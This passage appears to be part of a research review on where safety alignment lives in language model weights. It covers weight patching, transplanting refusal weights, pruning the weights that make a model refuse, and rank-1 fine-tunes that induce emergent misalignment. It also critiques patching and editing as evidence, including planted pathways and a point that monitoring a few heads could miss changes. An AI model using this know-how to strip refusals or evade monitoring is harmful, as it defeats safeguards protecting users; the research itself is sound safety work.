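Results from small open models may not carry over to larger ones. Frank compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four families, and the strongest single-head effect in the directional intervention was weaker in the larger model every time. In a conference abstract, Frank reports that the largest reduction was 58-fold, in a 72-billion-parameter model, and that the effect shifts from single heads to bands of heads across neighbouring layers as models grow. A search that tests one head at a time could therefore miss most of the mechanism in a larger production model, even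 with full access to its activations.

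## Evidence from weights: transplants, pruning and small trained changes

Alignment training changes a model's weights, the numbers that stay fixed while the model runs. A base model and its aligned version produce different activations on the same input only because their weights differ, but the activations can differ in places where the weights do not. Researchers have therefore copied weights between models, deleted them, and trained only small changes to them to see what is enough to alter behaviour.

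### Stored parameters and active states

Suppose a component multiplies its input x by a weight w. If training changes the weight to w′ and the input to x′, the change in the component's output has two parts:

w′x′ − wx = (w′ − w)x′ + w(x′ − x)

Training can change a component's output by changing the component's own weight or by changing earlier parts of the model, which alters its input. Suppose a component multiplies its input by a weight of 2, and training leaves that weight unchanged but raises the input from 1 to 3. The output rises from 2 to 6. Activation patching copies the 6 into the base model and attributes the whole change to the component, whereas copying the component's weight into the base model leaves the output at 2. Something similar may have happened in the 17-head repair.

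The rank of a weight change can also differ from the rank of the activation shift it causes, so a low-rank shift doesn't prove that the weight change is low-rank. Suppose training adds a matrix that doubles the first number of an input and keeps the second. This matrix has rank 2, but if the inputs are (1, 0) and (3, 0), the shifts are (2, 0) and (6, 0), which lie along one direction.

### Weight patching

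Sun and colleagues introduced weight patching, which replaces the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron in the base model with those from the tuned model and runs the hybrid on the same prompt. The patched component still receives its input from the base model, so its measured effect excludes improvements elsewhere in the tuned model.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on six formatting instructions, such as answering in capital letters or without commas. A formatting rule applies to a whole answer, so the probability of one token is a poor score. They instead took the tuned model's average activation with the instruction minus its average without it, and measured how closely a model's state matched this direction by cosine similarity. A component's effect is its recovery on that score:

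effect = (hybrid's similarity − base model's similarity) / (tuned model's similarity − base model's similarity)

The two kinds of patching identified largely different components. On the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching identified attention heads in the middle layers, and weight patching identified MLP neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the middle-layer heads badly damaged performance, but restoring only those heads recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues infer that the early neurons store the learned response to the instruction, while the heads gather it and pass it on.

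They also searched for the neurons that feed the top 20 heads. In each of three Llama models, the overlap between these neurons and those found by weight patching averaged about 35%. Both searches favour neurons whose weights changed a lot, so some overlap was likely anyway.

The comparison between heads and neurons is slightly uneven because Sun and colleagues copied all of a neuron's weights but only a head's query and output weights. They left out the key and value weights because several heads share them in some models, so a head that had learned something through those weights would have scored too low. Testing every neuron exactly takes about 20 days for the 13-billion-parameter model. A gradient estimate took 28 seconds but found only about half of the top 1,000 neurons.

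Weight patching can miss components too, because trained late weights may have little effect without the trained early layers, as in Zhou's hybrids.

### Copying refusal weights in bulk

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied much larger sets of weights and counted refusals directly. In their first pair of models, the donor was RealSafe-R1-7B and the recipient was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 28 layers. In the second, the donor was saferlhf_ultra_sft and the recipient was Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

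From each of three sets of harmful prompts, they kept 30 that the donor refused and the recipient answered. A hybrid that behaved like the recipient would therefore refuse about 0 of the 30 prompts in each set, and one that behaved like the donor would refuse about 30. Choosing prompts this way makes the two behaviours easy to tell apart, but the counts cannot be used to estimate how often a hybrid would refuse harmful requests in general.

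The table shows refusals out of 30 on TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, in that order:

| Weights copied into the recipient | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| MLP weights in layers 8–11 only | 7, 3, 10 | 2, 0, 1 |
| All weights in the first half of the layers | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| All weights in the second half of the layers | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |

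Copying the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. On another 100 harmful prompts, the first pair's MLP hybrid refused 61 and its attention hybrid refused 8. Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal is stored mainly in the MLPs.

However, the MLPs in these models also contain far more weights. In the first pair, the MLPs of four layers have about as many weights as the attention of all 28. Copying the MLP weights of layers 8–11 restored 7, 3 and 10 refusals, barely more than the 5, 2 and 10 from copying attention weights. On the 100 extra prompts, copying four-layer MLP blocks restored between 4 and 13 refusals, and copying attention restored 8. The MLPs therefore hold more of the transferable refusal in total, but the experiment gives little evidence that they hold more per weight.

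### The case for layers 8 to 11

Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and searched for the best combination to copy into the recipient. At each step they added the block that raised refusals most, until they had copied every block. They ran six searches, one for each combination of model pair and prompt set, and layers 8–11 came first in all of them.

That agreement is weaker than it sounds, because in four of the six searches layers 8–11 beat the next-best block by only one refusal. In the other two they tied with other blocks, and Zong and colleagues broke the ties by counting answers that were safe but not refusals. In one of those ties, on SGXSTest with the second pair, no single block restored any refusals.

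Differences this small are within the noise, because the models sampled their answers with some randomness. All three searches on the first pair end with the same hybrid, which has every MLP block from the donor, yet it refused 3, 3 and 6 of the same 30 harmless prompts.

In the larger test, layers 8–11 again restored the most refusals, 13 out of 100, but layers 20–23 restored 11. When Zong and colleagues copied attention and MLP weights together, the second half of the first pair's network restored 44 refusals, while the first half, which contains layers 8–11, restored 24. The evidence suggests that layers 8–11 contribute to refusal in both pairs, but it doesn't show that they account for most of it.

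Results for single layers within the block were also unstable. In the first pair, layers 8 and 10 together restored 7 refusals on TwinPrompt, as many as the whole block did. On SGXSTest they restored none, although layer 8 alone restored 5.

### When more aligned weights mean fewer refusals

In five of the six searches, adding a block sometimes lowered the number of refusals. For the first pair on TwinPrompt, the counts after each addition were 7, 11, 16, 17, 21, 24 and 19. The six-block hybrid therefore refused more harmful prompts than the hybrid with all the donor's MLP weights.

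Part of this drop may come from the search method. At each step, the search keeps the block with the highest count, which tends to favour counts that are high by chance. Only one block remains at the last step, so no such selection occurs there. The final drop on the 100-prompt set was only from 64 to 61. Several of the other drops were of a single refusal.

The second pair offers better evidence that blocks depend on one another. On TwinPrompt, copying the pair's eight blocks separately restored 3 refusals in total, while copying them together restored 21. On AdvBench, the figures were 1 and 17. The behaviour therefore does not appear to be stored in one place.

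Several blocks together could cause a refusal that no single block causes, even if the blocks don't interact. Suppose a model refuses when an internal signal exceeds 4, and each of eight blocks adds 0.6. One block produces no refusal, while all eight bring the signal to 4.8 and cause one. The refusal counts don't add up across blocks even though the contributions to the signal do. Measuring a margin as well as counting refusals would help distinguish this case from a true interaction between the blocks' effects on the signal.

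### Over-refusal and the second pair

Transplanting the first pair's MLP weights also caused unnecessary refusals. The MLP hybrid refused 11 of 30 harmless TwinPrompt requests, while the attention hybrid refused none. On a set of 100 harmless prompts, the MLP hybrid refused 33 and the attention hybrid refused 2.

Zong and colleagues selected these prompts by the same kind of disagreement, keeping harmless requests that the donor wrongly refused. The 33% is therefore the share of these mistakes that the hybrid repeated, not its error rate on ordinary questions. The hybrid refused 61% of the harmful prompts, which suggests that the MLP transplant carried over more of the donor's justified refusals than of its mistakes.

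The two pairs also differ in what they can isolate. RealSafe-R1-7B is the recipient model after further safety training on about 15,000 examples, so the weight difference reflects that training. In the second pair, the recipient is listed as plain Llama-3.1-8B, but Zong and colleagues and the donor's hosting page, Featherless' *skyai798/saferlhf_ultra_sft* (2025), both describe the donor as a fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

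If the recipient was the plain base model, the two models share an architecture but not a training history. The copied weights then reflect both the later safety training and Meta's instruction tuning, which affects behaviours from following a conversation to refusing harmful requests. This could explain why single blocks had so little effect, because a base model with four instruction-tuned layers may not behave like an assistant at all. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the recipient would isolate the later safety training.

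### Separating safety from general ability

In an earlier study, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) deleted weights from two aligned models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 chat. They reported that about 3% of the weights, or 2.5% of the ranks, were critical for safety.

Wei and colleagues estimated how much each weight mattered for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for answering ordinary instructions. One of their scores multiplies a weight by the gradient of the model's error, much as attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation. They call individual weights "neurons", so their neuron figures are not comparable with counts of MLP neurons.

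Removing the weights that mattered most for refusals stopped the 7-billion-parameter model from refusing, but also cut its average accuracy on six general tests from 0.58 to about 0.35. Many of those weights evidently supported general abilities too, so Wei and colleagues excluded any weight that also scored highly for ordinary answers. For example, if weights 1 to 4 matter most for safety and weights 3 to 6 for general ability, only weights 1 and 2 count as safety-critical.

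To isolate the ranks related to safety, they used SVD to find the main directions of each weight matrix's output, once on refusals and once on ordinary answers. They then kept only the part of the refusal directions that was perpendicular to the ordinary-answer directions.

Removing the small set of weights that remained made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests, while its average accuracy stayed above 0.5. These weights were therefore necessary for refusal but not for most of the other abilities tested. But the study counted any answer without a refusal phrase as compliance, so some of these answers may not have been harmful.

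Wei and colleagues ranked weights within each row of each matrix, which spreads the candidates across the whole network. Likewise, 2.5% of ranks means up to about 100 of the 4,096 directions in each matrix. The sparsity they found is therefore not evidence that safety is concentrated in a few critical layers. They also found less overlap between safety and general ability in MLPs than in attention, which is at least compatible with Zong and colleagues' results.

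Probes were again a poor guide to what a model uses. Probes on over half of the attention heads could separate harmful from harmless instructions with more than 95% accuracy. But removing the best-scoring heads weakened refusal less than removing the isolated weights did, when both reduced the model's accuracy by the same amount.

### Freezing the critical weights

If safety were stored only in the critical weights, protecting them should protect refusals. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on harmless general instructions. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model then failed to refuse:

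| Share of weights frozen | After 10 training examples | After 100 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped when the training was very brief, but after 100 examples even freezing two-thirds of the weights made little difference. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. A weight can be necessary for refusal and still offer no protection against fine-tuning, because training can change other weights that override its effect. Lee and colleagues later tried freezing the published safety layers, with similarly discouraging results.

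Later work has mostly used the idea of sparse safety weights to repair models. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) edits a sparse set of safety neurons so that the model processes harmful requests in less common languages more like those in well-covered ones. Across eight languages, this substantially reduced the success of attacks in the less common ones. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) strengthens refusal by adding a rank-1 change, built from a refusal direction, to every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Both papers show that small edits can be enough to improve safety, but the second applies its edit at every depth, so it gives little evidence about which layers matter.

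### Training a rank-1 change on purpose

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains a small matrix that is added to them. In the smallest version, the added matrix has rank 1 and consists of two vectors, a and b. For an input x, the adapter's effect is:

change in output = (a · x) b

If a is (1, 0, 1), b is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and x is (2, 5, 1), the dot product of a and x is 3 and the adapter adds (1.8, 2.4, 0). Another input would change how much of b the adapter adds, but not the direction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers, compared with almost 17 million in the full matrix.

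Such a small change can have wide effects. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Turner et al. (2025) and Soligo et al. (2025) used a single rank-1 adapter to produce emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads beyond the narrow training data.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues also looked for a direction behind the effect. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that they extracted one from a rank-1 fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Adding it to the original model induced misalignment, and removing it from that fine-tune and two others reduced misalignment. Most cosine similarities between directions from models trained on different harmful datasets were above 0.8.

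All these fine-tunes started from the same aligned model, so the result shows only that several narrow datasets can push one model in much the same direction, which may have existed before the fine-tuning. Separately trained models may not share it.

### Later tests of the shared direction

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components as well as shared directions. They used rank-32 adapters to fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each fine-tune, they copied one attention head's output at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the original model's state towards the misalignment direction at layer 23. Of the 368 candidate heads, three ranked in the top five for all three fine-tunes.

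They then replaced each fine-tune's top five heads with the original model's versions while it wrote answers:

| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers before | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers, so this is good evidence that the chosen heads matter, although the test used only nine prompts. The result does not show that the chosen heads store the misalignment. They are all in layers 17 to 22, just before the layer where Haseeb and Tahir measured the direction, and may gather signals from earlier changes, as the middle-layer heads seemed to do in the formatting study. Copying only the chosen heads' trained weights would test whether they store the misalignment or gather it from earlier changes.

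Whether models share a direction also depends on their training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, again found high cosines between the directions of models trained on different kinds of advice, such as 0.77 for medical and financial advice in Olmo-3.1-32B. But the cosine between the medical-advice and insecure-code directions was −0.04. In the medical model, removing the insecure-code direction increased misalignment, while removing the model's own direction reduced it.

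Even the format of the data mattered. In Qwen2.5-32B, the cosine similarity between a model trained on medical advice and one trained on the same advice rewritten as code was only 0.46. Changing only the format also reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues conclude that there is no general misalignment direction, and their results do limit the original finding to similar datasets.

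They also found that fine-tuning had less effect on prompts further from the training data. The further a prompt's activation was from the average training prompt in the original model, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 settings. They used the best layer in each setting and averaged over groups of prompts, and both choices tend to raise a correlation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence that activation shifts on training and test prompts occupied moderately to highly overlapping directions.

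Measurements of misalignment are easily skewed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced misalignment with single adapters and with adapters throughout the model. A few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, but the paper traced much of the apparent reversal to differences in answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the measured rate can change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

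### Low-rank and full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt tested directly whether a low-rank change behaves like an unrestricted one. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, once with rank-32 adapters and once by updating every weight. The instruction-tuned model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 3.4% of the time with adapters and 0.3% of the time with full fine-tuning on the same data.

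The shift in activations also differed, with a cosine to the misalignment direction of 0.17 after rank-1 training and −0.10 after full fine-tuning. With a separately constructed direction, the cosine was negative for all the instruction-tuned versions but still lowest for full fine-tuning. The ordering is therefore better supported than the difference in sign. Learning rates also differed between the two methods, so rank may not be the only cause.

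Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure code as a separate skill, so it uses an existing tendency towards misbehaviour as a shortcut, while full fine-tuning can learn the narrow skill. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did produce broad misalignment, at a rate of around 20%, so the result depends on the data as well as the method.

Even when the direction was causal, suppressing it did not always reduce misalignment. In the model fully fine-tuned on medical advice, removing the direction cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, but steering the model away from it during training raised them from about 19% to 28%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also notes these opposite effects. Training a model to avoid one direction may lead it to learn the behaviour another way.

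### What ordinary alignment training does to the weights

The experimenter chooses the rank of an adapter, so a successful rank-1 adapter shows only that one low-rank change is enough to produce the behaviour in that model. Many other changes might also be enough. For example, if refusal needs an extra 10 points of some signal, an adapter in one layer can supply all 10, which makes that layer critical. Unrestricted training might instead add 1 point in each of ten layers, producing the same refusal without a critical layer.

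The models in these experiments had already learned to tell good advice from bad and to give either kind, so a small adapter may only need to switch between abilities that took far larger changes to build. Ordinary alignment training has to teach a base model much more.

Nor does the mathematics of training force its changes to be low-rank. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, write the gradient for a weight matrix as a sum over training tokens:

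gradient = δ₁a₁ᵀ + δ₂a₂ᵀ + … + δₙaₙᵀ

Here a is the matrix's input at one token, and δ describes how the error changes with the matrix's output. Each term has rank 1, but their sum can have a much higher rank if both a and δ vary in direction across tokens. Repetitive refusals could keep the rank low, as Labunets' experiments suggest, but varied data may not.

Ruscio and Thompson measured the direction of weight changes in 14 comparisons of base models with their aligned versions. In the matrices that compute attention scores, the 50 main directions of the layer's input contained about twice the share of the change expected from random changes. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, that is still only about 2.4% of the change by squared size. In the matrices that write to the residual stream, the changes lined up with the directions that most affect next-token predictions about as much as random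 changes would.

The same pattern appeared late in pre-training and in separate runs that trained one model on ordinary text, on example answers and on preferences, so it is not specific to alignment. Training any single group of matrices could still adapt the model effectively, which means that the behaviour could also be held in places other than those that ordinary training changes. An adapter that works in one location therefore does not show that ordinary training would have used that location.

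A more direct test would subtract the base model's weights from those of a normally aligned model, add only the few largest SVD components of each matrix's difference to the base model, and measure both refusals and ordinary answers. If those components produced selective refusal, and equally large components from an unrelated fine-tune did not, that would be evidence that alignment training itself had made a low-rank change.

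## Tests of whether patching and editing locate anything

Patches, transplants and adapters change a model at a chosen place. When the model's behaviour then changes, researchers often take this as evidence that the behaviour is located there. Several studies have tested that inference directly.

### Tracing facts and editing them

Meng and colleagues chose which MLP layer to edit by causal tracing, their method of corrupting a prompt with noise and restoring internal states. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best where tracing has the largest effect. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* checked this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, the researchers restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. They then used Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME,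 to make the model give a false answer, and scored each edit by:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the false answer, so a complete success scores 1.

The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for editing GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

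This result is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little for tracing to predict. The researchers also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never explained more than another 3.2%. It helped most when the goal was to make the model answer a noisy prompt correctly, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

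The researchers conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where a run carries information about a fact, while a successful edit shows where a change can override that information. Patching results for refusal may therefore be a poor guide to which layer to repair. Nguyen and colleagues' steering test supports this, since the layers with the highest patching scores were the worse place to strengthen refusal.

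### Optimised edits at random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. They began by applying inference-time intervention, a published method for making models more truthful, to Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Their data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

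The method trains a probe on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. It then takes the difference between each selected head's average activations on true and false answers, and adds a multiple of that difference to the head's output as the model writes. Language models then judge whether the new answers are truthful and informative.

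Using this simple edit, Wang and Veitch compared the selected heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The selected heads did significantly better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Many localisation studies test no further than a comparison like this one.

However, the same activations had both selected the heads and supplied the edits. A head with an inaccurate probe may also give a noisy direction, so its edit could fail even if a better edit at that head would work. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each location. They trained a rank-1 change in each layer:

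change in the residual stream = (a · o) W b

Here o contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, W is the matrix that writes those outputs to the residual stream, and a and b are trained vectors. Setting b to zero for all heads except the chosen ones makes the edit write only through those heads. The training objective resembled DPO and used pairs of true and false answers.

Optimised edits to the 16 selected heads did about as well as full fine-tuning, which here meant training the same kind of edit without restricting it to particular heads. But edits to random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then trained a separate edit at each of 24 randomly chosen heads. Five of these single-head edits matched full fine-tuning, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy.

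These single-head edits are less local than their name suggests, because each edit writes through one head but its strength, a · o, can depend on every head in the layer. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, so they may have some special role in how the model rates answers, even if they have none in what it writes.

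### Which localisation claims survive

Wang and Veitch tested one behaviour in one model, but a single counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that a behaviour must be located wherever an edit can produce it. Training puts new information into the edit. If the edit succeeds, later layers respond to what it writes, but the chosen head may never have written anything similar before the edit. The same objection applies to the rank-1 adapters that produce emergent misalignment, and to any direction that researchers optimise until the behaviour changes.

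The result also counts against claims that one location is uniquely important. If about a fifth of randomly chosen heads can control truthfulness, monitoring only the 16 selected heads could miss a change made elsewhere.

Patching with natural activations is a different test because the copied activation comes from an unaltered run. It contains only what the model computed there, and the researcher has not trained it to produce the behaviour. Random heads are also a more informative control here. In Haseeb and Tahir's misaligned models, for example, replacing the chosen heads reduced misalignment much more than replacing random ones. Wang and Veitch's work also does not refute claims that a component is necessary, because they did not test removing a head's contribution.

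Steering with a difference of means falls between these cases. The direction comes from natural activations, but researchers choose its strength and often try many layers before reporting the one that works best.

### Dormant pathways

Even a patch that uses natural activations can mislead if it copies only one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network whose output equals its input. For an input x, the hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is the third number plus twice the second.

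The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Only the third carries the signal. Suppose the target run has an input of 1 and the source run has an input of 5. Patching along different directions gives:

| Direction patched | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
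| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch reproduces the source run's output exactly, although it leaves the number that carries the signal unchanged. The two runs differ along the mixed direction because the disconnected number differs between them. Patching the target run along that direction also changes the dormant number, which changes the output. Recovery is 1, but the patch has created a pathway that the network does not normally use.

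This could happen in the MLPs of real transformers, which have many disconnected dimensions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer computes 3,072 numbers, and a matrix reduces these to 768, which are added to the residual stream. Changes along at least 2,304 dimensions therefore have no effect on the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in the name-completion task, where GPT-2 small must choose the name that the sentence has mentioned only once. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it changes the output as intended. The patch was meant to switch the information about which name came first, so that the model would choose the wrong name. They applied DAS to the residual stream after layer 8 and to that layer's MLP, which earlier work had found contributed almost nothing to the task.

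The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name:

| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. Even with its weights replaced by random matrices, which could not have learned anything about names, the MLP had a direction with a stronger effect.

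The residual-stream direction passed both checks. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the attention of the later heads that copy the name. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is a safer place for such patches because every update to that token position passes through it, so no earlier component can send the signal around the patch, as one can when the patch is in an MLP.

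Dormant pathways may also explain why researchers can edit facts in places where tracing does not find them. ROME adds a rank-1 matrix to an MLP's weights, and Makelov and colleagues show that intervening on one activation direction can often approximate the effect of this edit. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore work by opening a new pathway through an MLP that did not store the fact.

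### The reply to the illusion argument

Researchers who had developed DAS disputed this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They argue that natural activations also vary along disconnected directions, so a faithful direction may well have a disconnected part. In their view, the examples reflect how networks represent information and are not illusions.

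They also argue that the test can reject a correct answer. In the toy network, the third number carries the signal by construction. The connected part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction loses 80% of its effect and counts as an illusion.

That calculation depends on leaving the vector shorter than unit length. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it would make the loss larger, but the standard patching formula gives the opposite result. The unit vector is (0, 0.894, 0.447), and patching along it gives exactly 5. However, the misleading mix has the same connected part after rescaling, so it passes the test too. The toy network has only one connected direction, so it cannot show whether the test works. GPT-2's MLP has up to 768 such directions, so the test can distinguish between them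 there.

Two further objections concern the evidence from real models. The first is that patching along the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues, who report accuracies of around 85% in their own work, interpret this as a failed search. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this task, so patching one of them matters if it removes nearly half of the logit difference, even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. The second objection is that Makelov and colleagues' experiment on facts trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, which risks overfitting. Such a direction may only make the model return one particular answer.

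Neither objection explains why patching the whole MLP failed. If copying everything a component computed does not change the model's answer, a strong effect from one direction inside it is poor evidence that the component normally supplies the signal. The component might contain two signals that normally cancel out, but it would still be wrong to claim that it controls the behaviour.

### States that no prompt produces

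The dormant pathway is one example of a wider problem. Interventions can put a model into a state that no real prompt would produce. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that patching individual coordinates can produce unnatural states like this for almost any shape of natural distribution. They also measured such departures in real models with three common methods, including DAS and difference-of-means steering.

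An intervention that moves activations outside their natural distribution is harmless if later layers ignore the change, or if only the sign of a number affects the output and the intervention changes just its size. It is harmful when it activates something that is inactive on real inputs.

Grant and colleagues give an example that uses a difference of means, the method used to find most refusal directions. Class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). A later neuron adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and is active only if the total is positive. The totals are 0, 0, −1 and −2, so the neuron is inactive for all four.

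The difference of means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), whose total is 0.5. The neuron becomes active and switches the output to class A, while the neurons that normally signal class A stay inactive. Adding the same vector to the second class B activation also switches the output, but through one of the normal neurons. The same steering vector can therefore work through the natural mechanism on one prompt and through an artificial one on another.

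The pathway matters if researchers conclude that the model normally uses the direction to refuse, but not if they claim only that adding the direction makes the model refuse.

An intervention can also have effects that do not appear on the test prompts. In an extension of the example, the steered network gives the intended answer until another input exceeds 0.75, when it switches to a third answer. Without steering, the network gives the third answer only if that input exceeds 1. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting how far they move activations from the natural distribution. They also trained DAS to stay closer to natural activations, which reduced the departures in a 7-billion-parameter model without lowering accuracy. They did not find a general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

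### Pathways planted on purpose

Detecting harmful departures is hard to study because nobody knows which mechanism a real model uses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit became active only when the input to a later MLP went further in some direction than it did on any test prompt, so the pathways were inactive in normal use but an intervention could activate them. An intervention that produced the intended answer only with the pathways on had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

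In one grammatical task, the model chose between a singular and a plural verb after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions and compared ways of detecting those that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Some tests measured the distance between the altered activation and natural ones. Another test reran the model while holding each later MLP neuron within the range seen in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the margin disappeared. A variant of this test first moved the later activations towards similar natural ones.

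Some pathways pushed individual neurons outside their natural range. Others kept every neuron within its range, so that only the combination was unusual. The table shows AUROCs across the four models and both tasks, where 0.5 is chance:

| Test | Some neurons out of range | Every neuron in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to natural activations (two measures) | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Limiting later neurons to their natural range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
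| Moving towards natural activations, then limiting | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations was often worse than chance at telling wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones, because the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger change. Later layers may therefore process an activation unnaturally even if it looks natural where the researcher intervenes.

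The downstream test worked well when neurons left their natural range, but the benchmark favours it in those cases. The natural range of newly added units is zero, so holding them within it is nearly the same as switching the pathway off. The pathways that kept every neuron in range are the harder test, and no method detected them reliably in every model.

Optimised searches were especially likely to find the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when DAS was trained with the out-of-range pathways present, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on them. On the verb task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but reached 76% in Qwen. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the main directions that carried the genuine signal, it still sometimes succeeded, and on the pronoun task it did so mostly through planted pathways. This strengthens Makelov and colleagues' warning by showing that gradient descent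 will often use a hidden pathway if one is available.

In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of pronoun successes that relied on these pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The penalty did not fix the restricted searches, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on these pathways.

### How often unmodified models showed the problem

Planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often, so Liu and Chen ran the downstream test on the four models without any planted pathways, adding the name-completion task in three of them. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. For patches of the whole residual stream at one position, the figure was zero in every model and task.

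The exception was a restricted form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen excluded from the search the direction that ordinary DAS had found and the largest component of variation, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task failed the test, as did 10 of 71 on the pronoun task. All of these failures came from interventions at the last token. Liu and Chen treat them as possible cases of a wrong mechanism, because they cannot confirm this without a planted pathway. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes from the same kind of search failed the test.

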